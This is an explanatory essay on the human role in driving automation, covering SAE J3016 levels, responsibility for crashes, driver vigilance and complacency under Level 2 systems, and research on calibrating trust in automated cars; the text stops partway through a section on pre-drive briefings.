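# Trust, oversight and responsibility in automated driving: the human role

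## What does the human still do when a car drives itself?

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the driving on a sustained basis. The products range from motorway assistants that keep a car in its lane to taxis with nobody in the driving seat. All of them still depend on people: a driver who watches the road or waits for a signal to take over, staff who advise the car from an office, and the engineers and managers who decided beforehand where it may run. SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the standard vocabulary for dividing up this work in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a person can). Most of the dispute about the human role concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

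### One motorway trip in three cars

Suppose a commuter with forty kilometres of motorway ahead of her can choose between three cars, one with partial automation (Level 2), one with conditional automation (Level 3) and one with high automation (Level 4). All three systems work only on motorways, so on the slip road she must steer, watch the road and deal with anything that goes wrong, whichever car she chose.

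Once she is in her lane, she switches the system on. The Level 2 car now steers and controls its speed, but she must keep watching the road because the system can detect and respond to only some of what happens there. The Level 3 car also monitors the road, so she may look away as long as she stays fit to drive and able to notice a takeover request, the car's signal that she must resume driving. In the Level 4 car she is a passenger, even behind the steering wheel, and may go to sleep.

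Suppose a driver comes to a crash where emergency crews are directing traffic. In a Level 2 car, she has to notice the scene herself and brake or steer, whether or not the system reacts. If a Level 3 system can't handle the scene, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts down her phone and takes the wheel. A Level 4 system either drives through or stops the car safely without her.

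Then a radar sensor fails. At Level 2 the driver must immediately take over whatever the system can no longer do. At Level 3 she gets another takeover request, and the car slows down until she responds. At Level 4 the car switches to a backup, or pulls onto the hard shoulder and turns on its hazard lights.

A burst tyre is harder for the Level 3 driver because the system may not issue a takeover request. SAE International expects her to feel the car pull to one side and respond. It does not expect her to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, because that does not affect how the system drives. The standard calls this duty "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, just as a person can hear a telephone ring without having watched it. The Level 3 driver therefore has less to do than the Level 2 driver, but unlike a passenger she must still be ready to act.

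Near her exit, the Level 3 car issues a takeover request and the Level 4 car gives an alert that may look and sound much the same, but sleeping through them has different consequences. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, separates trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which she must do so to reach her destination. If she sleeps through the Level 4 alert, she misses her exit and wakes up in a stationary vehicle. The Level 3 car depends on her to take over for safety. It may have an emergency routine that stops it in its lane with the hazard lights on, but the definition of Level 3 does not require one.

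### Levels, limits and the safe stop

SAE International's levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include deciding where to go and when. The level depends on who does which part of the task, who steps in when the system cannot continue, and whether the system works only under limited conditions.

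| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Stepping in after a failure or at a limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited |
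| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

An automation level applies to a feature while it is running, so one car can operate at several levels. It might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 parking function, and its owner might take on all of these roles in one morning.

The last column refers to the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which the maker designed the feature. All of these conditions must hold at once, and the domain can be very small. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the German Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. A level therefore means little without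 its domain. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks where almost nothing unexpected can happen, and SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather would be harder to build.

At Levels 3 and 4, the system has to recognise the limits of its domain and not run outside them. Drivers could easily miss that the definition of Level 2 contains no such requirement and leaves them to decide when using the feature is appropriate. Unless the manufacturer has added a block, a Level 2 feature designed for motorways may activate on a country road with junctions and cyclists, where the only safeguard is the driver's knowledge of what the feature was designed for.

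When a trip cannot or should not continue, a person or the system must bring the car to what the standard calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system can make this stop without relying on a driver. Some Level 3 systems can do so in favourable circumstances, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder alongside, but they remain Level 3 because they need the driver in other circumstances. Even at Level 4, the stop can be uncomfortable, since the car may end up at the roadside or halted in its own lane, depending on the failure.

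### What a level leaves open

SAE International uses its levels of driving automation to name categories, not to rank systems by safety or performance, so a Level 4 system is not necessarily safer than a Level 3 one. In the standard's words, the levels are "assigned, rather than measured". Tests cannot establish a system's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer intends the system and the person each to do. Two cars could behave identically for a month and still have different levels if one manufacturer told its customers to watch the road and the other told them they did not need to.

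The roles also stay the same when people fail to perform them. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still defined as the person ready to take over, and a prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver sits in it with her hands near the wheel. This is a reasonable way to sort systems, but the classification cannot show whether anyone is able to do the job. Under the Level 3 definition, the system issues its request to take over "within sufficient time" for an appropriate response, and experiments on takeover times have to establish how many seconds that is. The Level 2 definition assumes that the driver keeps checking a system that rarely errs, which is hard to do given the limits of human attention. SAE's standard describes monitoring the user as a likely countermeasure to misuse, including overreliance caused by complacency, and as useful mainly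 at Levels 2 and 3.

Carmakers choose the level of automation, so commercial reasons can shape what the person in the seat has to do, and in late 2026 most of those reasons favour Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2 and require drivers to keep their eyes on the road (TimesLIVE, *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028*, 2026). Level 3 products are few. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that S&P Global found BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreating from theirs in April because of cost, weak demand, slow regulation and manufacturers' liability, although Ford and General Motors plan eyes-off systems for 2028 and Volkswagen is aiming for deliveries in China in 2027. Level 4 reaches the public mainly as robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, claims more than 500,000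 paid rides a week across 15 metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*.

### The people around the system

*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard began as a shared technical vocabulary and expanded over the years to cover people's roles. The standard still defines only the people who use or run a vehicle, and a full account of the human role has to include a few others.

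The supervising driver monitors and corrects the system in a Level 2 car. She is driving the whole time, even when her hands are in her lap. The driver on call belongs to Level 3; SAE's term is "fallback-ready user", and the law in some countries has its own names for similar roles. A test operator supervises an unfinished system. Her task closely resembles the supervising driver's, but she is paid to do it, often on a system that is meant to run without a supervisor once it is finished. A passenger has no part in operating the vehicle, wherever she sits.

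Robotaxis also involve people who are not in the car. A remote assistant advises the system from elsewhere without steering the car in real time. For example, if a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, the assistant can look through the cameras, see that it is an empty bag, and tell the system to proceed. The system still does all the driving. A remote driver, by contrast, brakes and steers from a distance, which SAE International does not count as driving automation. Fleet staff also check that vehicles are fit for service, send them out, and deal with the police when there is an incident.

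Other road users also take part in automated driving, without having agreed to. A driver who flashes her headlights to invite an overtaking car, or a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign, creates conditions the system may respond to, but neither becomes a driver of the automated car. Pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the risk, and they usually cannot tell whether an approaching car is automated or at what level.

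The designers and managers are furthest from the road. They are absent when the supervising driver fails to brake, but they defined her role. The manufacturer sets the system's requirements, its operational design domain, its level of automation, and what counts as proper use. SAE International acknowledges that the limits of the domain may reflect expected revenue and the company's approach to risk as well as engineering.

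### Four senses of responsibility

There can be several answers to who was responsible for a crash, partly because so many people are involved and partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to illustrate these meanings, and distinguished role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. *Hart on Responsibility* examines this scheme. For car crashes, it is more useful to modify the scheme slightly by splitting liability into deserving blame and owing compensation, and treating capacity as one of the things blame depends on.

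In a hypothetical crash, the commuter is in the Level 2 car at dusk, and a maintenance lorry is standing partly in her lane. The system does not recognise the lorry, and she is looking at the navigation screen. The car hits and injures a worker.

The harm happened because the software held its speed, she did not brake, and the lorry was where it was. Something can cause harm without being at fault, as when a burst tyre causes a death.

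A duty to prevent harm comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. The commuter had this duty because Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road. The lorry's crew had it if closing the lane was their job, and the manufacturer had it because it could foresee stationary vehicles on motorways.

Blame depends mainly on control and knowledge, the two conditions that philosophers most often attach to moral responsibility. The commuter would deserve less blame for glancing at a map for one second than for watching a film for ten minutes. If engineers had reported earlier failures to detect parked lorries and managers had left the feature unchanged, the company would deserve some of the blame, perhaps most of it. If the commuter had suffered a first, unforeseeable seizure, she would still have been a cause of the crash but would deserve no blame.

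The worker has hospital bills in every version of the story. Someone may owe compensation without having done anything wrong, as when an insurer pays for the consequences of that seizure. A legal system can decide who pays before it decides whether anyone behaved badly.

The answers change if the same collision happens in the other two cars. In the Level 3 car, with no takeover request and no evident fault in the vehicle, the commuter was entitled to look at the screen, so the question becomes whether the company that told her she could look away is responsible. In the Level 4 car she is a passenger, with no more duty to watch for lorries than someone on a bus. The people who designed, approved and operated the system might be to blame, but they may have taken every reasonable precaution. If they did, a worker has been badly hurt and compensation may well be due, but it is hard to name anybody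 who deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

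## Can people supervise a car that rarely fails?

The commuter who hit the maintenance lorry in a Level 2 car had a duty to watch the road. Blaming her makes sense only if people can keep watching a machine for a mistake it may not make for weeks. Long before anyone sold a car that steered itself, psychologists doubted that people could do this.

### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of these doubts. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. The operator is then left to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and to monitor the rest, a mix of work that nobody chose to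 suit human abilities.

One of the tasks is taking over by hand, but physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to correct and when. A once-expert operator who now only monitors may overcorrect and make the process swing above and below its target. She then can't easily tell whether the readings result from a fault in the plant or her own clumsiness. She also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong by the time she takes over. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants depended on monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

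The other task is monitoring. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She argues that an automatic alarm must therefore watch for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also something incoherent about asking a person to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account.

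Two of Bainbridge's practical conclusions are relevant to cars. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. She also argued that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the plant.

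Her argument applies only partly to driving. Owners of Level 2 cars have no employer to put them through simulator training, but they still drive by hand to the motorway and around town, so they get practice that a plant operator might not. A busy road also gives them more to watch than a dial that never moves, so the half-hour limit can't be assumed to apply. There is much better evidence about drivers' attention than about their loss of skill, which remains a conjecture. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 driving, lists skill loss among the questions that need long-term research.

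### How a watching driver misses things

A supervising driver may miss a hazard because she has been watching too long, has stopped checking, or has lost track of the traffic. These failures often occur together, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they look for them. It comes from time spent on the task and does not depend on what the driver believes about the car. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe how partial automation on a motorway encourages it by giving the driver almost nothing to do in a monotonous setting. In one simulator experiment described by the Department for Transport's reviewers, drivers had to distinguish vehicles stopped safely from vehicles stopped in a dangerous position. With Level 2 automation, they got worse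 at this as the drive went on. Towards the end they also reported more hazards that were not there, so they had not just become more reluctant to report hazards. In manual driving, such false alarms became less frequent.

*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* summarises a comparison using four real cars, a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Vigilance fell further in Level 2 than in manual driving, by amounts that varied considerably between the cars. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, which used electrical brain responses to measure attention, distinguishes an effect of low demand, which can begin early in an automated drive, from fatigue, which appears after prolonged driving with or without automation. Some of the decline in a Level 2 driver's attention on a long motorway trip would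 therefore also have occurred in manual driving.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has usually worked. A complacent driver may be wide awake and answering her messages promptly, so coffee would not help her as it would a tired driver. Her behaviour is easy to understand, since she has looked away many times and nothing has happened. Bainbridge expected that plant operators, too, would not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls had run acceptably for a long period.

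Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver can lose it while looking straight ahead, because people build much of this knowledge by acting on it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who must suddenly brake has no time to do this. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than they did in manual driving, with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard had fully developed.

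### When fewer failures do not mean fewer crashes

A small calculation shows why these lapses could cancel out improvements in the technology. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let a "failure" be any situation in which the car will crash unless the driver steps in. Then:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver, who has to correct it fairly often, misses 5% of the failures. If every missed failure causes a crash, the car crashes once every 20,000 miles. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. The driver now has to correct it so rarely that she misses half of the failures, and the car still crashes once every 20,000 miles.

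| Failures | Share the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 5% | One per 20,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 50% | One per 20,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 20% | One per 50,000 miles |
| One per 100,000 miles | 100% | One per 100,000 miles |

The two effects don't have to cancel out. In the third row, the driver is four times as likely to miss a failure, but failures are ten times rarer, so crashes fall. In general, a better system reduces crashes as long as the driver's chance of missing a failure rises by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

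Drivers can't miss more than 100% of failures, so the share they miss can grow at most twentyfold from 5%. Once failures are more than twenty times rarer than at the start, crashes must also be rarer, even if the driver never intervenes, as in the last row. On these figures, the danger lies in between, when the system is reliable enough that drivers stop watching but still fails too often to be safe without their attention.

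The model omits crashes that the driver would have caused but the system prevents, so it can't be used to judge whether any of these cars is safer than an ordinary one. It also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. It uses a single number for the share of misses, although a driver will notice a car lurching out of its lane more easily than one that continues smoothly towards a parked lorry. For this reason, Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, and warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it.

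Failures may also cluster in conditions such as fog, when the driver sees poorly too. Some crashes could begin with a misunderstanding about who is driving. In an Australian road study described by the Department for Transport's reviewers, drivers repeatedly believed the car was still in automated mode when it had returned to manual control.

### A month with Pilot Assist

Serious failures are too rare to count in a small study on public roads, so researchers mostly record what drivers do the rest of the time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did this with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers gave volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, and filmed them for a month.

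The first results appeared in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The institute later found errors in its video coding, recoded all of the Volvo footage and excluded data from a second group, who had driven a Range Rover. In the corrected results, the ten Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as they had been at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

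The second number is more striking but may be less worrying. A driver with folded arms will need a moment longer to steer, but she may be watching the road closely, while a driver with one hand on the wheel may be reading her phone. The signs of disengagement included using a phone and adjusting controls on the console, which take attention off the road. The ratios also don't show how common each behavior was to begin with. A very rare behavior can become seventeen times as common and still be rare, and in a group of ten, one or two people can shift the result.

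In a later study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 S90 for four weeks. The researchers compared highway driving with and without Pilot Assist, looking for visual-manual activities such as eating, grooming and using electronics. During the three years of data collection, the cars received two software updates. The first changed the lane-centring and the second changed the attention reminders, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups by the software version they had driven.

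All three groups did more of these activities with Pilot Assist on than with it off, including the people who hardly ever used it. In the first two groups, distraction while using the system increased between the first and second halves of the month. It didn't increase in the third group, but only because those drivers were distracted from the start, for more than 30% of their time using Pilot Assist. The third group also had the newest attention reminders, but the results don't show that the reminders backfired. The researchers had by then started to recruit only people who did a lot of highway driving, and Ian Reagan, who led the study, said that they couldn't attribute the differences between groups to the software.

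Every version of the system required hands on the wheel, but this evidently did not keep drivers' attention on the road. In a parallel study of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers learned to respond to its reminders by quickly nudging the wheel and then continuing what they were doing.

In both Volvo studies, drivers' behavior changed over weeks, as it would if they were learning that the system usually copes. Tiredness during a single trip would not produce that pattern, so the results fit automation complacency better than vigilance decrement. The studies don't report what share of failures drivers miss. The volunteers also seem to have decided for themselves when to use Pilot Assist, and some may have switched it on because the road was easy or because they wanted to eat. If so, the system did not cause all of the extra distraction.

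Crash investigations seem to support this. Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation he and his colleagues had seen. But these investigations leave out the trips on which a distracted driver got home safely, so they cannot show how much disengagement raises the risk.

### Seeing the obstacle and doing nothing

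*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments that staged an automation failure for 106 drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead with great precision. After thirty minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag.

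The first experiment was a baseline. The 30 drivers' only instruction was to supervise the car, which gave no attention reminders. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because in this experiment the car braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 76 drivers were better prepared. Sixteen read a short manual about the system's limitations and their own role, and sixty had classroom training with examples of situations in which they would have to intervene, including objects in the lane. If they looked away for too long, they got a message to look ahead. The reminders kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

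In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers and timed each reaction. The obstacle first came into view about eleven seconds ahead, as the driver's car came over a crest. The car in front then hid it again until it swerved, which left around three seconds. All but one of the 76 looked at the road continuously for the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, almost half never started to steer, and none braked.

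Telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Of the 30 drivers given this instruction, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to take their hands off. Pipkorn and colleagues add that the instruction might help in other emergencies, such as when the car itself steers abruptly the wrong way.

The drivers who crashed differed from the others in what they expected of the car. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected it to deal with the obstacle, although the researchers had told them that it might not. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to swerve is not alarmed to see the obstacle growing larger, because she would also see this just before the car swerved, so she waits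 for the car to act and realises too late that it won't. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced the answers, and they treat the link only as an association.

This is a problem for any remedy that only checks where the driver is looking. In the last few seconds before the crash, a camera would have classified nearly all of the crashers as attentive. It could have shown that they were able to see the obstacle, but not that they were relying on the car to deal with it. However, an earlier analysis of the same drivers found that 70% of the crashers had looked relatively little at the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a record of gaze over the whole drive could have given some warning.

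Victor and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should either design automation that does not depend on the driver or make sure drivers unmistakably understand that they have to lead. The researchers' training sessions attempted the second, and were more thorough than the training most car buyers are likely to get.

The track had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and researchers sat in the back seat. Some participants may have assumed that their employer would not let them come to harm. No group drove manually, so we don't know how many participants would have hit a rubbish bag at 70 km/h without automation. The experiments show that a driver can look at an obstacle and still leave it to the car, but the 28% should not be taken as an estimate of how often this happens on real roads.

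### What the British review found

The UK Department for Transport has to write rules for more capable driver-assistance systems, so it commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to review the wider research. *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 1 April 2026) reports the findings. The reviewers started with 6,210 papers, used a language model to discard about a thousand irrelevant ones, and ended with 102 that met their criteria. They chose 59 of these for relevance and quality, giving priority to research on real roads. Thirty of the studies used real-world driving.

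The studies mostly agree that drivers using Level 2 systems paid less attention, monitored less and understood the situation less well than when driving manually. They were also sleepier, although a Swedish motorway study found that this was mainly a problem at night.

In one study of Tesla owners, however, drivers kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot engaged. Several experiments on real roads, some using electrical recordings from the brain, found drivers as engaged with Level 2 automation as without it. Most studies of mental workload also found little or no difference, which counts against the idea that a supervising driver has nothing to do.

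Experience may explain part of the conflict. Participants in the experiments that found no loss of engagement had never used such a system, and the Department for Transport's reviewers suggest that novelty may have kept them interested. A study that observed drivers over 20 months found that those with experience of Level 2 were nearly twice as likely to do something else with the system on as when driving manually. Drivers who were new to it tended to do this less. If complacency takes weeks to develop, an experiment lasting one drive will not detect it.

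Many of the 59 studies lasted only one drive or a little longer, usually with a researcher present and instructions on how to use the system. Samples were often small. The real-world studies had between 10 and 132 participants, many of them students or employees of car companies. The reviewers found no calculations showing whether the samples were large enough to detect an effect, so some studies that reported "no difference" may have missed one. Only one study took place in the UK. The reviewers warn against relying too heavily on this research when writing rules for newer systems that start manoeuvres such as lane changes on their own.

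### Could driver and system still beat the driver alone?

Supporters of partial automation can accept nearly all of this and still think the technology saves lives. Manual drivers also get tired and look at their phones, and when they do, nothing holds the car in its lane. Before describing the problems of supervision, *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* sets out the expected benefits: a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance may protect a driver who is overloaded by heavy traffic or poor visibility. On this view, the system should be judged by whether a driver crashes less with it than without it, rather than by how she compares with a perfectly attentive driver.

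Another invented example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises once every 1,000 miles and that a manual driver mishandles 1% of them, which gives one crash per 100,000 miles. Now suppose that a Level 2 system handles 95% of these situations by itself. The supervising driver could mishandle almost 20% of the rest, nearly twenty times her manual rate, and still crash less often than she did when driving manually.

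The example favors the system by assuming that automation creates no dangers of its own and that the remaining 5% are no harder than the rest. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts and leave people the difficult ones, possibly with less practice and less idea of what is going on. The reply may still be right, but that depends on numbers that psychological experiments alone cannot provide.

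The crash data available in 2020 gave the reply little support. According to IIHS, field tests suggested that adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but does not steer, may have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. Adding lane centring turns adaptive cruise control into a Level 2 system, so the benefit of partial automation itself remained unproven. This was not evidence of harm, and a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. In 2026, the Department for Transport's reviewers were still asking for comparisons of crashes and near-misses between drivers who use these systems and those who do not.

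A convincing comparison would have to separate the effect of the system from the habits of its users. Drivers switch Level 2 on mostly where driving is easy, so a low crash rate per automated mile proves little. Researchers could instead take identical cars, all with automatic emergency braking, enable lane centring in a random half, and count every injury crash over a year or more, whether or not the system was on at the time. If the cars with lane centring crashed less, that would show that drivers were safer with it than without it, even if they often looked at their phones. Such a trial would need a very large fleet, because injury crashes are rare. Without a trial, researchers would have to match trips by driver, road, weather and time of day, and use vehicle logs to show whether the system was on just before each crash. Otherwise, a crash that began under automation could be counted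 as manual because the driver grabbed the wheel in the last second.

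## What makes drivers trust automation too much or too little?

The drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track had some reason to trust the car, because it had just steered itself precisely for half an hour. But they also trusted it to handle an object in the lane, which they had never seen it do.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most research on this problem starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that connects studies of trust between people with studies of how operators use machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A person trusts a machine if she expects it to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as letting the car steer or reading a message while it does.

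Lee and See use a model from social psychology to separate trust from behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A commuter who has seen her car hold its lane for weeks believes that it steers well, so she trusts it and intends to switch it on when she joins the motorway. She may still leave it off if she is exiting at the next junction. On another evening she may distrust the system but use it because she is exhausted. Filming a driver with her hands in her lap therefore does not measure her trust, and a questionnaire about trust does not show what she will do.

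In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance on automation can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance is not justified, usually because the user has unknowingly broken an assumption behind the design. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each from outside driving. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of their benefit. A driver misuses a motorway system if she lets it take her through a junction with cyclists. Switching it off on a long night drive, when it would have kept her in her lane, is disuse.

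### A dry motorway and a work zone

Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to distinguish the ways in which trust can fail to match a system's abilities. In an invented example, a Level 2 system copes without help in 99 of every 100 situations on a dry motorway and in 60 of every 100 in a work zone with cones and temporary lane markings. Drivers express their trust as the number of situations out of 100 that they expect the car to handle, although this leaves out the feelings that are part of trust.

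| | Dry motorway | Work zone |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can handle | 99 | 60 |
| A driver who trusts it everywhere | 99 | 99 |
| A driver who half trusts it everywhere | 80 | 80 |
| A driver who adjusts her trust | 97 | 60 |

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. The driver who trusts the car everywhere is well calibrated on the motorway but overtrusts it by 39 points among traffic cones. Resolution is how finely a driver's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Her trust has no resolution, and neither does that of the driver who half trusts the car, because their trust stays the same when capability drops sharply.

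A single trust rating can mislead, as the driver in the third row shows. She trusts the car too little on the motorway, where it performs well, and too much in the work zone, where it performs poorly. If she spends equal time on both kinds of road, the system's average capability is 79.5 and her trust is 80, so she would appear almost perfectly calibrated in a survey with one general question. Telling her to trust the car less would reduce her error in the work zone but increase it on the motorway.

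Specificity is the degree to which trust is placed in a particular part of the system. In the work zone, the car may keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead but lose track of the temporary lane. A driver whose trust is specific can leave the speed to the car and do the steering herself. Lee and See also include temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes over time, such as when rain begins or low sun dazzles the cameras.

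The last driver in the table still has to watch the motorway, even though her trust is almost exactly right. She expects to be needed in about three situations in a hundred. How much she should rely on the car also depends on what happens when it fails and who is responsible for catching the failure. Calibrated trust in a Level 2 system is compatible with constant supervision, and arguably requires it.

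### How trust grows, drops and recovers

Drivers have some trust in a car before they first switch on its automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a perspective article, describes layers of trust that Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015. People differ in how readily they trust automation in general, and they pick up expectations of a particular system from the media and from people they know. Once they start using the system, their trust depends mainly on what they see it do. According to the article, trust also varies with the situation, so a driver may trust the car in a bend but not while overtaking.

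Early experience shapes drivers' trust quickly. In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues that the article describes, 15 drivers read the manual section on adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell much. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road. Drivers therefore seem to base their understanding of the system on their usual route, which may not include any work zones.

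*Trust in automated vehicles* proposes that researchers measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has met. By that measure, a driver with 20,000 kilometres on one quiet motorway is still a beginner, though she may be confident because every kilometre has confirmed what she already believed.

In two simulator experiments at Ulm University, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019, *The more you know*) examined how a system's failures affect drivers' trust in it. In the first, 31 people with an average age of about 24 rode in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. Everyone received takeover requests. Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for one randomly chosen group but not for the other. The researchers asked participants about their trust repeatedly throughout.

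Kraus and colleagues found that drivers' trust rose while the automation worked without problems. It fell after a malfunction, which is reasonable, but also after a takeover request, even though a Level 3 car that issues one at the edge of its domain is working as designed. In both cases, trust recovered during the trouble-free driving that followed. The researchers had expected the drops, because people tend to assume that automation is nearly perfect and are disappointed by any limit.

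Drivers may not learn lasting caution from failures, since trust can recover within one simulated drive. A driver who has one bad moment in a work zone may soon trust the automation as much as before, including in work zones. Remembering that this car cannot follow temporary lane markings would help her more than a general unease that wears off. The malfunctions in the experiment carried little risk and nobody could get hurt, so they don't show how long trust takes to return after a real fright.

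In a later Level 3 simulator study, takeover requests seemed to have the opposite effect. In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 Korean students practised briefly and then received four requests, prompted by a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing the road. The researchers split them at the median into low and high initial trust groups, and trust in the low group rose after the first request. Meeting a limit and coping with it might reassure a doubtful driver. However, people selected for low scores on one questionnaire tend to score somewhat higher on the next anyway, because some of them scored low by chance. The study had no comparison group that drove without requests, so it can't show how much of the rise came from learning.

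The students who trusted the car more got more done on a tablet task while it drove. They did not take over measurably later, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest delay. Doing a tablet task while the car drives looks like appropriate reliance at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away, but it would be misuse in a Level 2 car.

### What a briefing can change

If drivers' first expectations come partly from what they hear, a carmaker or driving instructor could try to improve those expectations before the first trip. According to Kraus and colleagues, a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues found that what drivers learned beforehand about a system's trustworthiness affected their trust while using it. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites the same experiment for the finding that drivers with higher trust looked less at the road and more at their other task.

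The second experiment at Ulm tested more specific information by telling only some participants, before the drive, why the car could malfunction and how it would behave in its safe mode. When the malfunction came, trust fell temporarily among the uninformed drivers but not among the informed ones.

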